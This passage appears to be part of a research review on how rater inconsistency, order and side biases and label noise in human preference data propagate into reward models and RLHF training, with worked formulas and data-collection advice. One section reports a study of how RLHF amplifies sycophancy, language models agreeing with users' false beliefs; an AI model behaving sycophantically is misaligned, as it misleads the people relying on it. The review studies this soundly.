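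*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods directly. People scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The table shows the results for 500 pairs.

| Result from separate scores | Direct choice: tie | Direct choice: first answer | Direct choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
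| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The methods agreed on only about 41% of the pairs, and Bansal and colleagues describe the remaining 59% as an inconsistency problem. Most of these disagreements are mild, since in 45% of all pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

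Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth rater's direct choices with the verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half an agreement when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1%, so separate scores matched direct choices about as well as one rater's choices matched other people's. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the change of format caused less of the disagreement than the headline figure implies.

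Day-to-day shifts in how people rate are probably not the main cause either. When Bansal and colleagues gave the same two tasks to the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, which has no such shifts, its scores and choices agreed in 42% of cases. Different criteria for scoring and comparing may have contributed. In one example, the people who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who scored that answer by itself marked it down for being dense.

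*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose raters saw a prompt with two answers, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, and then chose between them in the same sitting. A shift in a rater's standards that day would apply to both scores and cancel when one was subtracted from the other. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the recorded preference. Raters chose just after writing down their scores, so a wish to be consistent may have strengthened the correlation.

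The scores still left out information, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that pairs derived from scores were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that people who score answers individually don't think about how the answers should rank, and that a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences.

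### Strength grades, ties and rankings

Raters who only choose between two answers need no standard beyond the answers themselves. Developers often want additional judgments, and these again depend on standards that can shift.

To grade the strength of a preference, a rater must decide how large a gap each label requires. Suppose a rater calls an answer "slightly better" when the perceived gap is below 1 and "better" when it is between 1 and 2. At a scale factor of 1, the rater records a gap of 1.2 as "better". If the factor falls to 0.8, the perceived gap is 0.96 and the rater records "slightly better". The same label would result if the factor stayed at 1 but the rater's cutoff rose from 1 to 1.3. Neither change affects which answer is preferred, so neither does harm if the developer uses only the direction of the preference.

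Some developers use the grade. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest grade, so a shift in a rater's cutoff for that grade would change which comparisons remained. Wang and colleagues tested a training formula that counts a "much better" three times as heavily as a "slightly better", which would give a rater more influence on days when differences seemed large. Their raters could also mark both answers as invalid if they were too bad to compare. This is an absolute judgment, so a rater who became stricter would remove more pairs from the data.

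A tie raises the question of how close two answers must be to count as equal. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) describes a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, with one extra number, δ, for how common ties are. If π_A and π_B are e raised to the power of each answer's score, the three outcomes have chances in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = π_A : π_B : δ · √(π_A · π_B)

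Suppose A is better by 1. With a δ of 1, A wins 51% of the time, B wins 19% and the rest are ties. If the rater is more reluctant to decide on another day and δ rises to 2, A wins 39% of the time, B wins 14% and 47% are ties. In both cases, A wins 73% of the comparisons that have a winner. In this model, a changing willingness to call ties affects how many usable labels a developer gets, but not the share that favors each answer. HelpSteer2-Preference avoided ties by offering no option for equally good answers, because Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look harder for small differences. But a rater who sees no difference must still choose, and a side bias or the memory of the last choice can then determine the choice.

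Rankings of several answers keep the protection of pairwise comparison only if the rater compares the answers with one another. An InstructGPT contractor with nine answers on the screen might instead have graded each one mentally while reading and then sorted them by grade. If the contractor became stricter by 0.1 points with each answer, they would grade the ninth 0.8 points lower than if they had read it first, the same difference as between the harsh day and the generous one. An answer that was 0.5 points better than another could then rank below it because the contractor read it later, even though both were on the same screen.

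## What preference data for language models show

Pairwise comparison can't rule out sequence effects, but most published studies of real preference data measure only whether people stick to their judgments. People may change their judgments for many reasons other than sequence effects, such as carelessness or differences in wording.

### Repeated items in PRISM

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). To start a conversation, a participant typed a message and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two of its answers at every later turn. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number, because the researchers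 wanted to prevent anchoring and keep the scores in one conversation from influencing those in the next.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same participant had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and found 683 pairs above their threshold. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%). One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

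However, the search matched pairs by prompt, so the answers could differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and only 44 of those had answers from the same model. In more than half of the 136 pairs, the participant gave different scores to different answers, which is not necessarily inconsistent. The filtering started from pairs with large score differences, so the results don't show how often people changed their score for an identical answer.

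Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strictest cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person probably had no real opinion. These included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk. They judged that people in another 14 cases had formed an opinion on the spot, for example when a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and then 54. Four cases looked like mistakes in using the scale or reading the answer, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole, because the researchers had selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent.

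The greeting's scores might instead reflect the context in which participants rated it. At the start of a conversation, participants rated several models' answers together, and their ratings decided which model they would talk to next. The same greeting could deserve a higher score beside three worse answers than beside three better ones. Later in a conversation, a polite reply can also suit one exchange better than another. The study did not test whether scores depended on the other answers on the screen, the previous conversation or the time already spent. Changes from one day to the next are an unlikely cause, since the task took participants 70 minutes on average and most repeats were probably minutes apart.

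### A misleading rate per person

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave inconsistent scores in 56.4% of their similar pairs. This is surprisingly high, given that only 20% of the 683 pairs were inconsistent.

The two figures probably differ because they come from different sets of pairs. An appendix repeats the count at several similarity thresholds. At the threshold used for the main result, it lists 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. The reported average difference of 23.7 points also fits this larger set better. Among the 683 pairs, 547 differed by less than 15 points, so the other 136 would have had to differ by more than 60 on average to produce the reported figure, but the 44 strictest cases differed by only 35.

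Most pairs in the larger set are probably different models' answers to the same opening message. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could yield up to 48,066 such pairs. People are supposed to score better and worse answers differently, so a rate of 56.4% in these pairs would be weak evidence of whether their judgments are stable.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts to a language model, rather than its answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 cases in which the same person had rated both prompts in a pair. In 240 of these cases, or 36%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median rate per person was similar, at about 37%, but nobody had rated more than seven pairs, so one pair could change a person's rate by 14 percentage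 points or more.

Four of the seven pairs asked for meaningfully different things. One prompt in a pair about gaining children's trust online concerned children under 12, for instance, and the other concerned teenagers. A large difference between the scores could be a considered judgment. The other three pairs made what the researchers regarded as the same request in different words:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Scores within 15 points | Scores more than 30 points apart |
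|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

People were consistent about the harmless question and much less consistent about the other two. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. The averages for the reactor prompts differ by 15 points, which suggests that the wording influenced many people in the same direction, since random lapses would mostly cancel out. But every participant saw the two prompts after different material. The analysis did not separate the effects of wording and order, so it can't show whether order had any effect.

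### Choices repeated days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
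|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Not all of the other 24 choices were reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". The margin of error is about 11 percentage points if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, but the real margin is probably wider because only ten people made them. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

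A test-retest agreement of 68% can arise without any sequence effect. Leaving ties aside, suppose a person has an 80% chance of choosing A, regardless of the day or the previous pair. The chance of choosing the same answer twice is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. To detect an effect of time, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that repeated its choices after a short interval. If those people agreed with themselves 80% of the time, some of the instability over three days would need an explanation other than chance, such as a change in criteria or fading memories of the first choice.

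In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) reports similar consistency over a longer interval. Fifteen annotators each compared answers in one of three formats and repeated a tenth of their judgments a week later. Consistency was 0.73 for a simple choice, 0.76 for a five-point scale and 0.84 for Du's own system of sliders. With only five people per format, the differences may reflect who was in each group.

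People can also disagree with themselves within minutes. In 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back for a new experiment, reported in *PRISM-X* (2026). Each participant talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100. The ranking and the scores put the same model first in only 68.8% of trials. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.57, so nearly four in five pairs of models were in the same order on both. Changes over days can't explain this disagreement, though the change of format may explain some of it.

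### Choices swapped without warning

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if their choice had been switched. Wu asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of answers each, all from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's early comparisons. After some choices, a new page showed the answer the worker had selected and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

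Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unnoticed. Some defended the answer they had rejected. One person chose one explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

The written reasons suggest that people remembered more than the 91% implies. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason still fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, although the page showed the other one. In 21% it fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting. Only an explicit objection counted as noticing, so people who felt that something was wrong but said nothing were counted as having missed the swap.

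The experiment shows that many choices are weakly held or quickly forgotten, and that people can justify a choice they did not make. The 91% is not an estimate of how many original labels were wrong, because nobody judged a pair twice and the swap happened after the choice. The experiment also does not show an order effect. A previous item should influence weakly held choices more easily, but Wu did not test this. The study did put the two answers on random sides, so its 1,000 choices could be used to check whether people tended to repeat or avoid the side they had just picked.

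### Right-hand and last-place advantages

In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, Wang and colleagues found that the second answer won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The rest counted as ties after averaging several raters' judgments. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second answer in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may have favored the answer they read last. The helpfulness scores show a similar gap, with the second answer scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Raters gave these scores before making their choice, but they scored both answers in the same task, so reading order could have affected the scores too. Showing some of the same pairs in reverse order would help separate the two explanations.

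The PRISM-X experiment avoids this problem because the software assigned models to the four positions at random, so each position should have received 25% of the first-place rankings. The last position received 28.6%, and the other three received between 23.2% and 24.1%. Kirk and colleagues estimate that being last instead of first multiplied a model's odds of winning by 1.19. This adds about 0.17 to a Bradley–Terry score, enough to win 54% of comparisons between two equally good answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 53% of the tasks that had a winner.

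PRISM-X provides good evidence of a small side bias in human judgments of language models. We can't tell from the imbalance in either dataset whether the previous comparison affected raters' choices.

### The missing direct measurements

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of a day effect or a previous-item effect in the pairwise labels used to train reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) listed fatigue, query order and anchoring among possible problems, but its evidence came from research on recommender systems.

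Du's paper contains the only apparent estimate of an effect of time on task. It gives a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for simple choices, 0.06 for the five-point scale and 0.03 for the sliders. Du doesn't define quality or explain how the rate was calculated. If 0.08 meant that accuracy fell by eight percentage points an hour, a rater who started at 80% would be down to 56% after three hours, barely better than guessing. The figures are too weak to use as estimates for other projects because there were five people per format and quality is undefined.

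In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), participants got faster as they compared 15 pairs of social media posts and decided which post in each pair moderators should review first. They took 31.7 seconds on average for the first pair, 21.1 for the second and 13.2 for the last. The researchers attribute this to growing familiarity with the task. Less careful reading could also explain it, and response times alone can't distinguish the two.

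*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used timing to check for fatigue among people who compared 60 pairs of stories. The raters judged each pair, which contained about 1,000 words, on six qualities. The fastest rater typically took 108 seconds per pair, which would require reading more than 500 words a minute even if the ratings took no time. The researchers kept this person's data partly because the pace stayed steady, and found that removing it changed the models' win rates by less than two percentage points. A steady pace suggests that the rater did not start rushing towards the end, but a rater can become stricter or begin to favor shorter stories without working any faster.

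Direct estimates are lacking partly because many datasets omit the necessary records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that timestamps are often available, but rater identities are less reliably recorded, and time on task, breaks and what a rater had seen before are usually missing. They hypothesize that distressing material changes what raters prefer, and that workers may carry the strain from safety labeling into ordinary comparisons. They propose a plan to test this and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. According to Kirk and colleagues, neither HH-RLHF nor the Chatbot Arena votes have stable user identifiers. Outside researchers therefore can't use the public HH-RLHF data to follow, from week to week, the twenty or so workers who made most of Anthropic's comparisons.

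PRISM and PRISM-X do identify their raters. PRISM participants chose their own topics and the order of their conversations, so a change in scores might reflect a change in material. In PRISM-X, the researchers randomized the order of four conversation topics, which allows a fairer test. But each participant worked for only about 52 minutes and completed four trials, too little to show how standards change over weeks of paid work. Community Alignment, a newer dataset with 233,000 comparisons from five countries, also records who preferred what. Researchers could look for sequence effects there if the records also include the order of each person's judgments.

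### The case for stable preferences

The instability in these studies may matter little for reward models. Much of it concerns greetings, close calls and contested values, while many training comparisons have a clearly better answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable in those cases. The consistent scores for the Goldman Sachs question support this expectation, as does, more tentatively, the higher retest agreement for strong preferences.

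Developers can also remove many of the doubtful cases. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each pair and kept the three most similar judgments. They then dropped the 10% of tasks where even these three differed widely and the 22% where the three averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Removing disagreement was bound to raise that figure, but the filter also removes many close calls, which a previous item could most easily reverse. As with the translation scores, it protects less against order effects when all the raters see the items in the same order.

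A more general argument is that errors average out over thousands of labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk agree that they should if the changes in raters' states are independent and centered on a stable preference. Suppose A is better than B by 0.3, so that raters choose it 57% of the time. If what they have just read adds 0.5 to A's lead as often as it subtracts 0.5, the average stays at about 57%. If it subtracts 0.5 in 80% of cases and adds 0.5 in the rest, the average falls to 50%, and collecting more labels won't restore A's lead.

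Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors tend to go in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Using only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. However, the consistency measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and it doesn't use repeated items. A careful rater who distinguishes mild from serious requests within a theme would therefore look less consistent than one who gives them all 95. The 13-point difference might at least partly reflect how people use the scale.

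The best evidence that preference data can be useful despite a good deal of inconsistency comes from PRISM. For the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues trained a model on the combined ratings of all PRISM participants. Two years after the original ratings, they asked returning participants to compare it with the original model and two others. Participants chose the newly trained model's first answer in 28.5% of trials and the original model's in 22.0%. The ratings therefore contained enough information to produce a model that people liked better, even though some of them were unstable. But the new model also wrote longer answers, and its advantage shrank considerably when the researchers accounted for length. This kind of test also can't reveal a bias that raters share, because a model that learns the bias will please them again.

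## How a sequence effect reaches the reward model

A reward model is not given the time of a rating or the rater's previous task, so a sequence effect can reach it only through the labels. The effect acts as noise if it has no consistent direction and the affected labels are spread randomly across prompts and answers. But if the affected labels cluster on certain topics or kinds of answer, the reward model can learn the effect as if it were a human preference.

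### Effects that average out

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a medical question, and the more cautious one is better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. An unaffected rater picks it 73% of the time. Now suppose that raters value caution more after a run of dangerous requests, which adds 1 to this answer's lead, and less after a run of light-hearted ones, which takes 1 away. The lead becomes 2 or 0, and the chance of picking the cautious answer becomes 88% or 50%. If the tasks come in random order and both cases are equally common, the average chance is

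(0.881 + 0.500) / 2 = 0.690

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives a score gap of ln(0.690 / 0.310) = 0.80. The gap is a fifth smaller because adding a point to the better answer's lead raises its chance of being chosen by only 15 percentage points, while removing a point lowers it by 23. More labels won't correct this, but the better answer still scores higher. The developer mainly loses precision, and would need about 60% more labels to be equally sure which answer is better.

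Tests with artificial noise suggest that reward models cope fairly well with errors of this kind. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend predicted by the researchers' theory still appeared, though slightly less clearly, and they suggest that noisy labels need a larger sample before the errors average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly moving labels for the strength of a preference one grade up or down barely affected the results. This was a test of noise, because the shifts had no consistent direction, although the researchers describe it as a test of systematic calibration errors. Replacing labels with arbitrary ones did more harm, though only gradually. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 76% with half and 53%, close to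 guessing, with all of them.

Disagreement between real annotators can average out too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers. The developers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the models scored 70.9% and 71.0% respectively. The single labels evidently contained enough information to train a model about as well, although this test can't reveal a bias that all three annotators shared.

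### When order goes with content

Now suppose that the vendor sorts the tasks by topic, so that medical questions always follow dangerous requests and cooking questions always follow light-hearted ones. The cautious answer is again better by 1 in both cases, but raters now pick it 88% of the time for medical questions and 50% of the time for cooking. Because the reward model takes the prompt as input, it can learn both patterns. It will give caution twice the reward it should in medical answers and none in cooking answers. The disturbances still average to zero across the whole dataset, but they no longer cancel within each topic. More labels would only bring the reward model's estimates closer to the wrong values.

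Some sequence effects still bias the reward model when tasks are shuffled. If raters grow impatient with long answers during the day and nothing offsets this, shuffling spreads the impatience evenly over all topics. The reward model then learns a small penalty for length on every topic, instead of a large penalty on the topics that raters judged late in the day.

Developers can easily avoid sorting by topic, but they have good reason to let the content change during a project. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a newer language model's answers unless it trains on examples of them. Meta therefore collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using the latest versions of its model to write the answers. Meanwhile, annotators moved from simple to more complex prompts, new annotators joined, and existing ones gained practice. The average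 answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or parts of words), and the share of pairs that annotators called nearly equal rose sharply.

If the annotators had also become less patient with long answers, it would have been very hard to distinguish this change from the arrival of longer answers and better models using only their labels. Their later standards would also have counted more, because the last four batches held 55% of the comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly describes vendor contracts in which more data arrives in later weeks.

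The early Anthropic data had a different imbalance. Bai and colleagues collected about 42,000 of their 44,000 comparisons on harmful requests in the first phase of the project and none in the last, so a change in standards between phases could look like a difference between the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks. They think the work probably improved as the project went on. Experienced workers may also have turned to more esoteric conversations because the developers discouraged repetition.

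Developers also collected preferences in rounds for later models. Meta gathered new preferences for Llama 3 in six rounds, made the prompts more complex as the model improved, and trained each round's reward model on all the preference data available by then (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Nie and colleagues report how well successive reward models predicted annotators' choices in four dated batches from late 2024, in which the annotators judged answers in existing conversations.

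| Latest batch in training | September choices | October choices | November choices | December choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward models were 72–75% accurate on batches their training covered, but 56–62% accurate on later ones. When annotators held live conversations with the chatbot instead, accuracy on later batches was 50–55%. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preference patterns. Training on new batches did not reduce accuracy on old ones, which they attribute to consistent guidelines.

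The table doesn't show whether the annotators, the prompts or the answers had changed. The steady scores on old batches don't rule out a change in standards, because if later answers look different from earlier ones, a reward model can learn a separate standard for each group and predict both sets of choices well. The two standards would conflict only where annotators had judged similar answers in both periods.

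### A lasting shift in preferences

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace how a shift in raters' judgments in one direction carries through to the finished language model. They focus on raters under sustained strain who come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation, but their formulas apply to any sequence effect with a consistent direction.

Let p₀ be the chance that an unaffected rater prefers answer A to answer B. A fraction f of the labels come from raters in an altered state, who prefer A with a chance that is higher by δ. The chance across all labels is then

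p = p₀ + fδ

In one of their examples, a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, so fδ is 0.03. If A and B are equally good, the overall preference for A rises from 50% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this preference exactly gives A an unearned lead of

Δr = ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12

This example spreads the affected labels evenly over the prompts. If they all fell on the same fifth of the prompts, perhaps because raters always worked through distressing topics at the end of a shift, raters would prefer A 65% of the time on those prompts. A's lead would then be 0.62 on those prompts, about five times as large as with an even spread, and the other prompts would be unaffected.

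Hiring more raters may help less than expected, because people who share a vendor, schedule and type of material may shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with the Kish design effect, a formula from survey research:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, the design effect is 20.9. If each rater gives one label, 1,000 raters provide as much information as 1,000/20.9, or about 48, independent raters. For two equally good answers, the standard error of the measured preference rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would be hard to detect.

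The correlation doesn't change the average shift, fδ, but it makes effects without a consistent direction less likely to cancel. If each group of 200 raters shares its own shift, 1,000 raters provide only five independent shifts, which are unlikely to average close to zero.

The values of f, δ and ρ in these examples are illustrative, so the formulas show how a shift would spread if it existed, but not how large it is in any real dataset. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. They also present the influence of distress on preference labels as a hypothesis.

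### From the reward to the answers

Reinforcement learning can enlarge a small error in the reward. If λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting version, then under ideal training an unearned lead of Δr multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by

exp(Δr / λ)

The table applies this to the two shifts above, assuming that the language model would otherwise give A and B equally often.

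| Penalty λ | A's share when raters' preference moves from 50% to 53% | A's share when it moves from 50% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 99.8% |

With a penalty of 1, the language model gives A exactly as often as the raters preferred it. A smaller penalty exaggerates the preference. At 0.1, a shift of 3 percentage points in the labels becomes a shift of 27 points in the answers. Llama 2's developers used penalties of 0.01 and 0.005, which would exaggerate the preference far more under the formula for ideal training. But that formula doesn't apply directly, because they rescaled the rewards first and trained for only 200 to 400 steps.

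A real language model can give far more than two answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their result holds for any behavior, such as opening with sympathy or writing at length. Training makes a behavior more common if it goes together with high rewards among the starting model's answers. When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately

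change in frequency ≈ q(1 − q) × (difference in average reward) / λ

where q is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behavior, and the difference is between answers with and without it. If 20% of answers open with sympathy, the difference is 0.12 and λ is 1, the share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.12, or about 2 percentage points. A behavior that the starting model never shows does not appear at all, whatever the reward. When the penalty is weak, the averages can mislead, because a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

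Picking the best of N answers has a similar effect. With 16 candidates, an answer whose reward beats 95% of the model's other answers is about seven times as likely to be returned as in ordinary sampling, while an average one is almost never returned. An unearned bonus therefore matters most when it helps answers reach the very top. In experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between agreeing and correcting answers were common, and that these gaps changed the models' behavior in every configuration tested.

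### Labels reversed at random

Wu reversed randomly chosen labels in the 160,800 training comparisons of HH-RLHF to test how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) reward models on the altered data and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows DeBERTa's results, averaged over five training runs.

| Training labels reversed | Fall in test accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs where the preferred answer changed |
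|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | – |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Wu also measured the reward margin, the average difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers. Reversing 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. These reversals were in addition to the errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu estimates at 10–15%. Gemma, the larger model, tolerated more errors, but two models are too few to predict how models much larger than these would behave.

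Accuracy is less sensitive than the margin because it counts only which answer scores higher. Reversing fewer than half the labels at random pulls every preference towards 50% but not past it, so with unlimited data the better answer would still score higher. A developer could offset a smaller margin with a smaller penalty in reinforcement learning, so the smaller margin is not serious by itself. The changed preferences in the last column are more concerning, though retraining on slightly different data would probably change some of them anyway.

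Wu then tested whether the reward models could still pick good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model chose the best from up to 64 of them. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks. Picks by the model with no added errors scored 0.335 points above a random choice. This advantage shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared at 50%. However, every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

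The zero at 50% was inevitable, because labels reversed half the time contain no information about which answer is better. The model trained on them still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and length. The comparison also favors the model without added errors, because the judge had learned from the same labels as that model.

When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal almost vanished and DeBERTa's preferred answer changed in 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed it in only 23%. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. These are also the pairs that a previous item can most easily tip, but a sequence effect would reverse only some of them, whereas Wu reversed them all.

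### Random errors and sequence effects

Random reversals affect obvious choices as often as close ones, whereas the influence of the previous task mainly changes close ones. When two answers are 1 point apart, the disturbance of +1 or −1 in the medical example lowers the better answer's share of choices as much as reversing 9% of the labels would. When they are 3 points apart, the same disturbance lowers that share only from 95% to 93%, while reversing 9% of the labels would lower it to 87%. Wu's main experiment may therefore overstate how much sequence effects harm clear comparisons.

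Random reversals favor neither answer, so reversing a random 3% of the labels for two equally good answers leaves the preference at 50%. Changing 3% of the labels from B to A instead raises the preference for A to 53%, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, and optimization can then exaggerate that preference. The thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% therefore don't measure how large a directional effect a reward model can tolerate.

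Developers usually test a reward model on labels held back from the same collection. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, such a test can't reveal a bias that is also present in the test labels. Suppose the shift makes raters prefer A to an equally good B 65% of the time. A reward model that has learned to favor A would score 65% on these comparisons, while an unbiased one, with no preference between the two, would score 50%.

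## Collecting preferences so that sequence effects can be measured

To detect a bias that affects a whole set of labels, a developer needs other judgments to compare them with, such as judgments of the same pair made after a different task or on a different day. Collecting these adds little cost if the developer plans for it before the raters start, but the developer can't recover the order of past comparisons if the software didn't save it.

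### What to record

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| A lasting, anonymous code for each rater | Tells a change in one person's choices from a change in who is rating |
| A code for each session | Allows a comparison of agreement within one sitting and between sittings |
| The exact order of everything the rater saw | Identifies the previous pair and the previous choice for every label |
| The time each pair appeared and the time of the answer | Gives speed, breaks and hours worked |
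| The side on which each answer appeared | Separates side bias from a habit of repeating the last side chosen |
| The version of the model that wrote each answer | Helps tell a change in the raters from a change in the answers |
| The version of the guidelines and of the rating screen | Dates any abrupt change that affects everyone |

The recorded order should include tasks that the rater skipped and labels that the developer later rejected. If the developer deletes these rows instead of flagging them, the pair listed before a label may not be the one the rater had just seen.

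Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full consistency checks are expensive, but suggest that even a small subset of repeated items would be informative.

### A separate order for each rater

A study of offensive tweets shows why it is useful to record the order in which people rate items, and why giving everyone the same order is a problem. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed 44,550 labels from 908 people, each of whom had judged a batch of up to 50 tweets. The data included each tweet's position. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

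However, everyone who judged a batch saw it in the same order, so each of the 3,000 tweets appeared in only one position. The later tweets may have been slightly milder by chance. Beck and colleagues' standard errors are about the size that 44,550 independent labels would give, but the 15 or so labels on each tweet are not independent. If labels on the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large. The trend for offensive language would then still be statistically significant, but the one for hate speech would not.

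The remedy is to give each rater a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend. The same pair of responses then comes early for one rater and late for another, or after a coding question for one and a dangerous request for another. This makes the effects measurable and turns much of the shared bias into noise.

In a random order, some successions of tasks may be rare by chance, whereas a balanced design fixes how often each one occurs. The table shows a Williams square for four kinds of task, with a fifth column added.

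| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Added 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Medical | Small talk | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| 2 | Medical | Dangerous | Coding | Small talk | Small talk |
| 3 | Dangerous | Small talk | Medical | Coding | Coding |
| 4 | Small talk | Coding | Dangerous | Medical | Medical |

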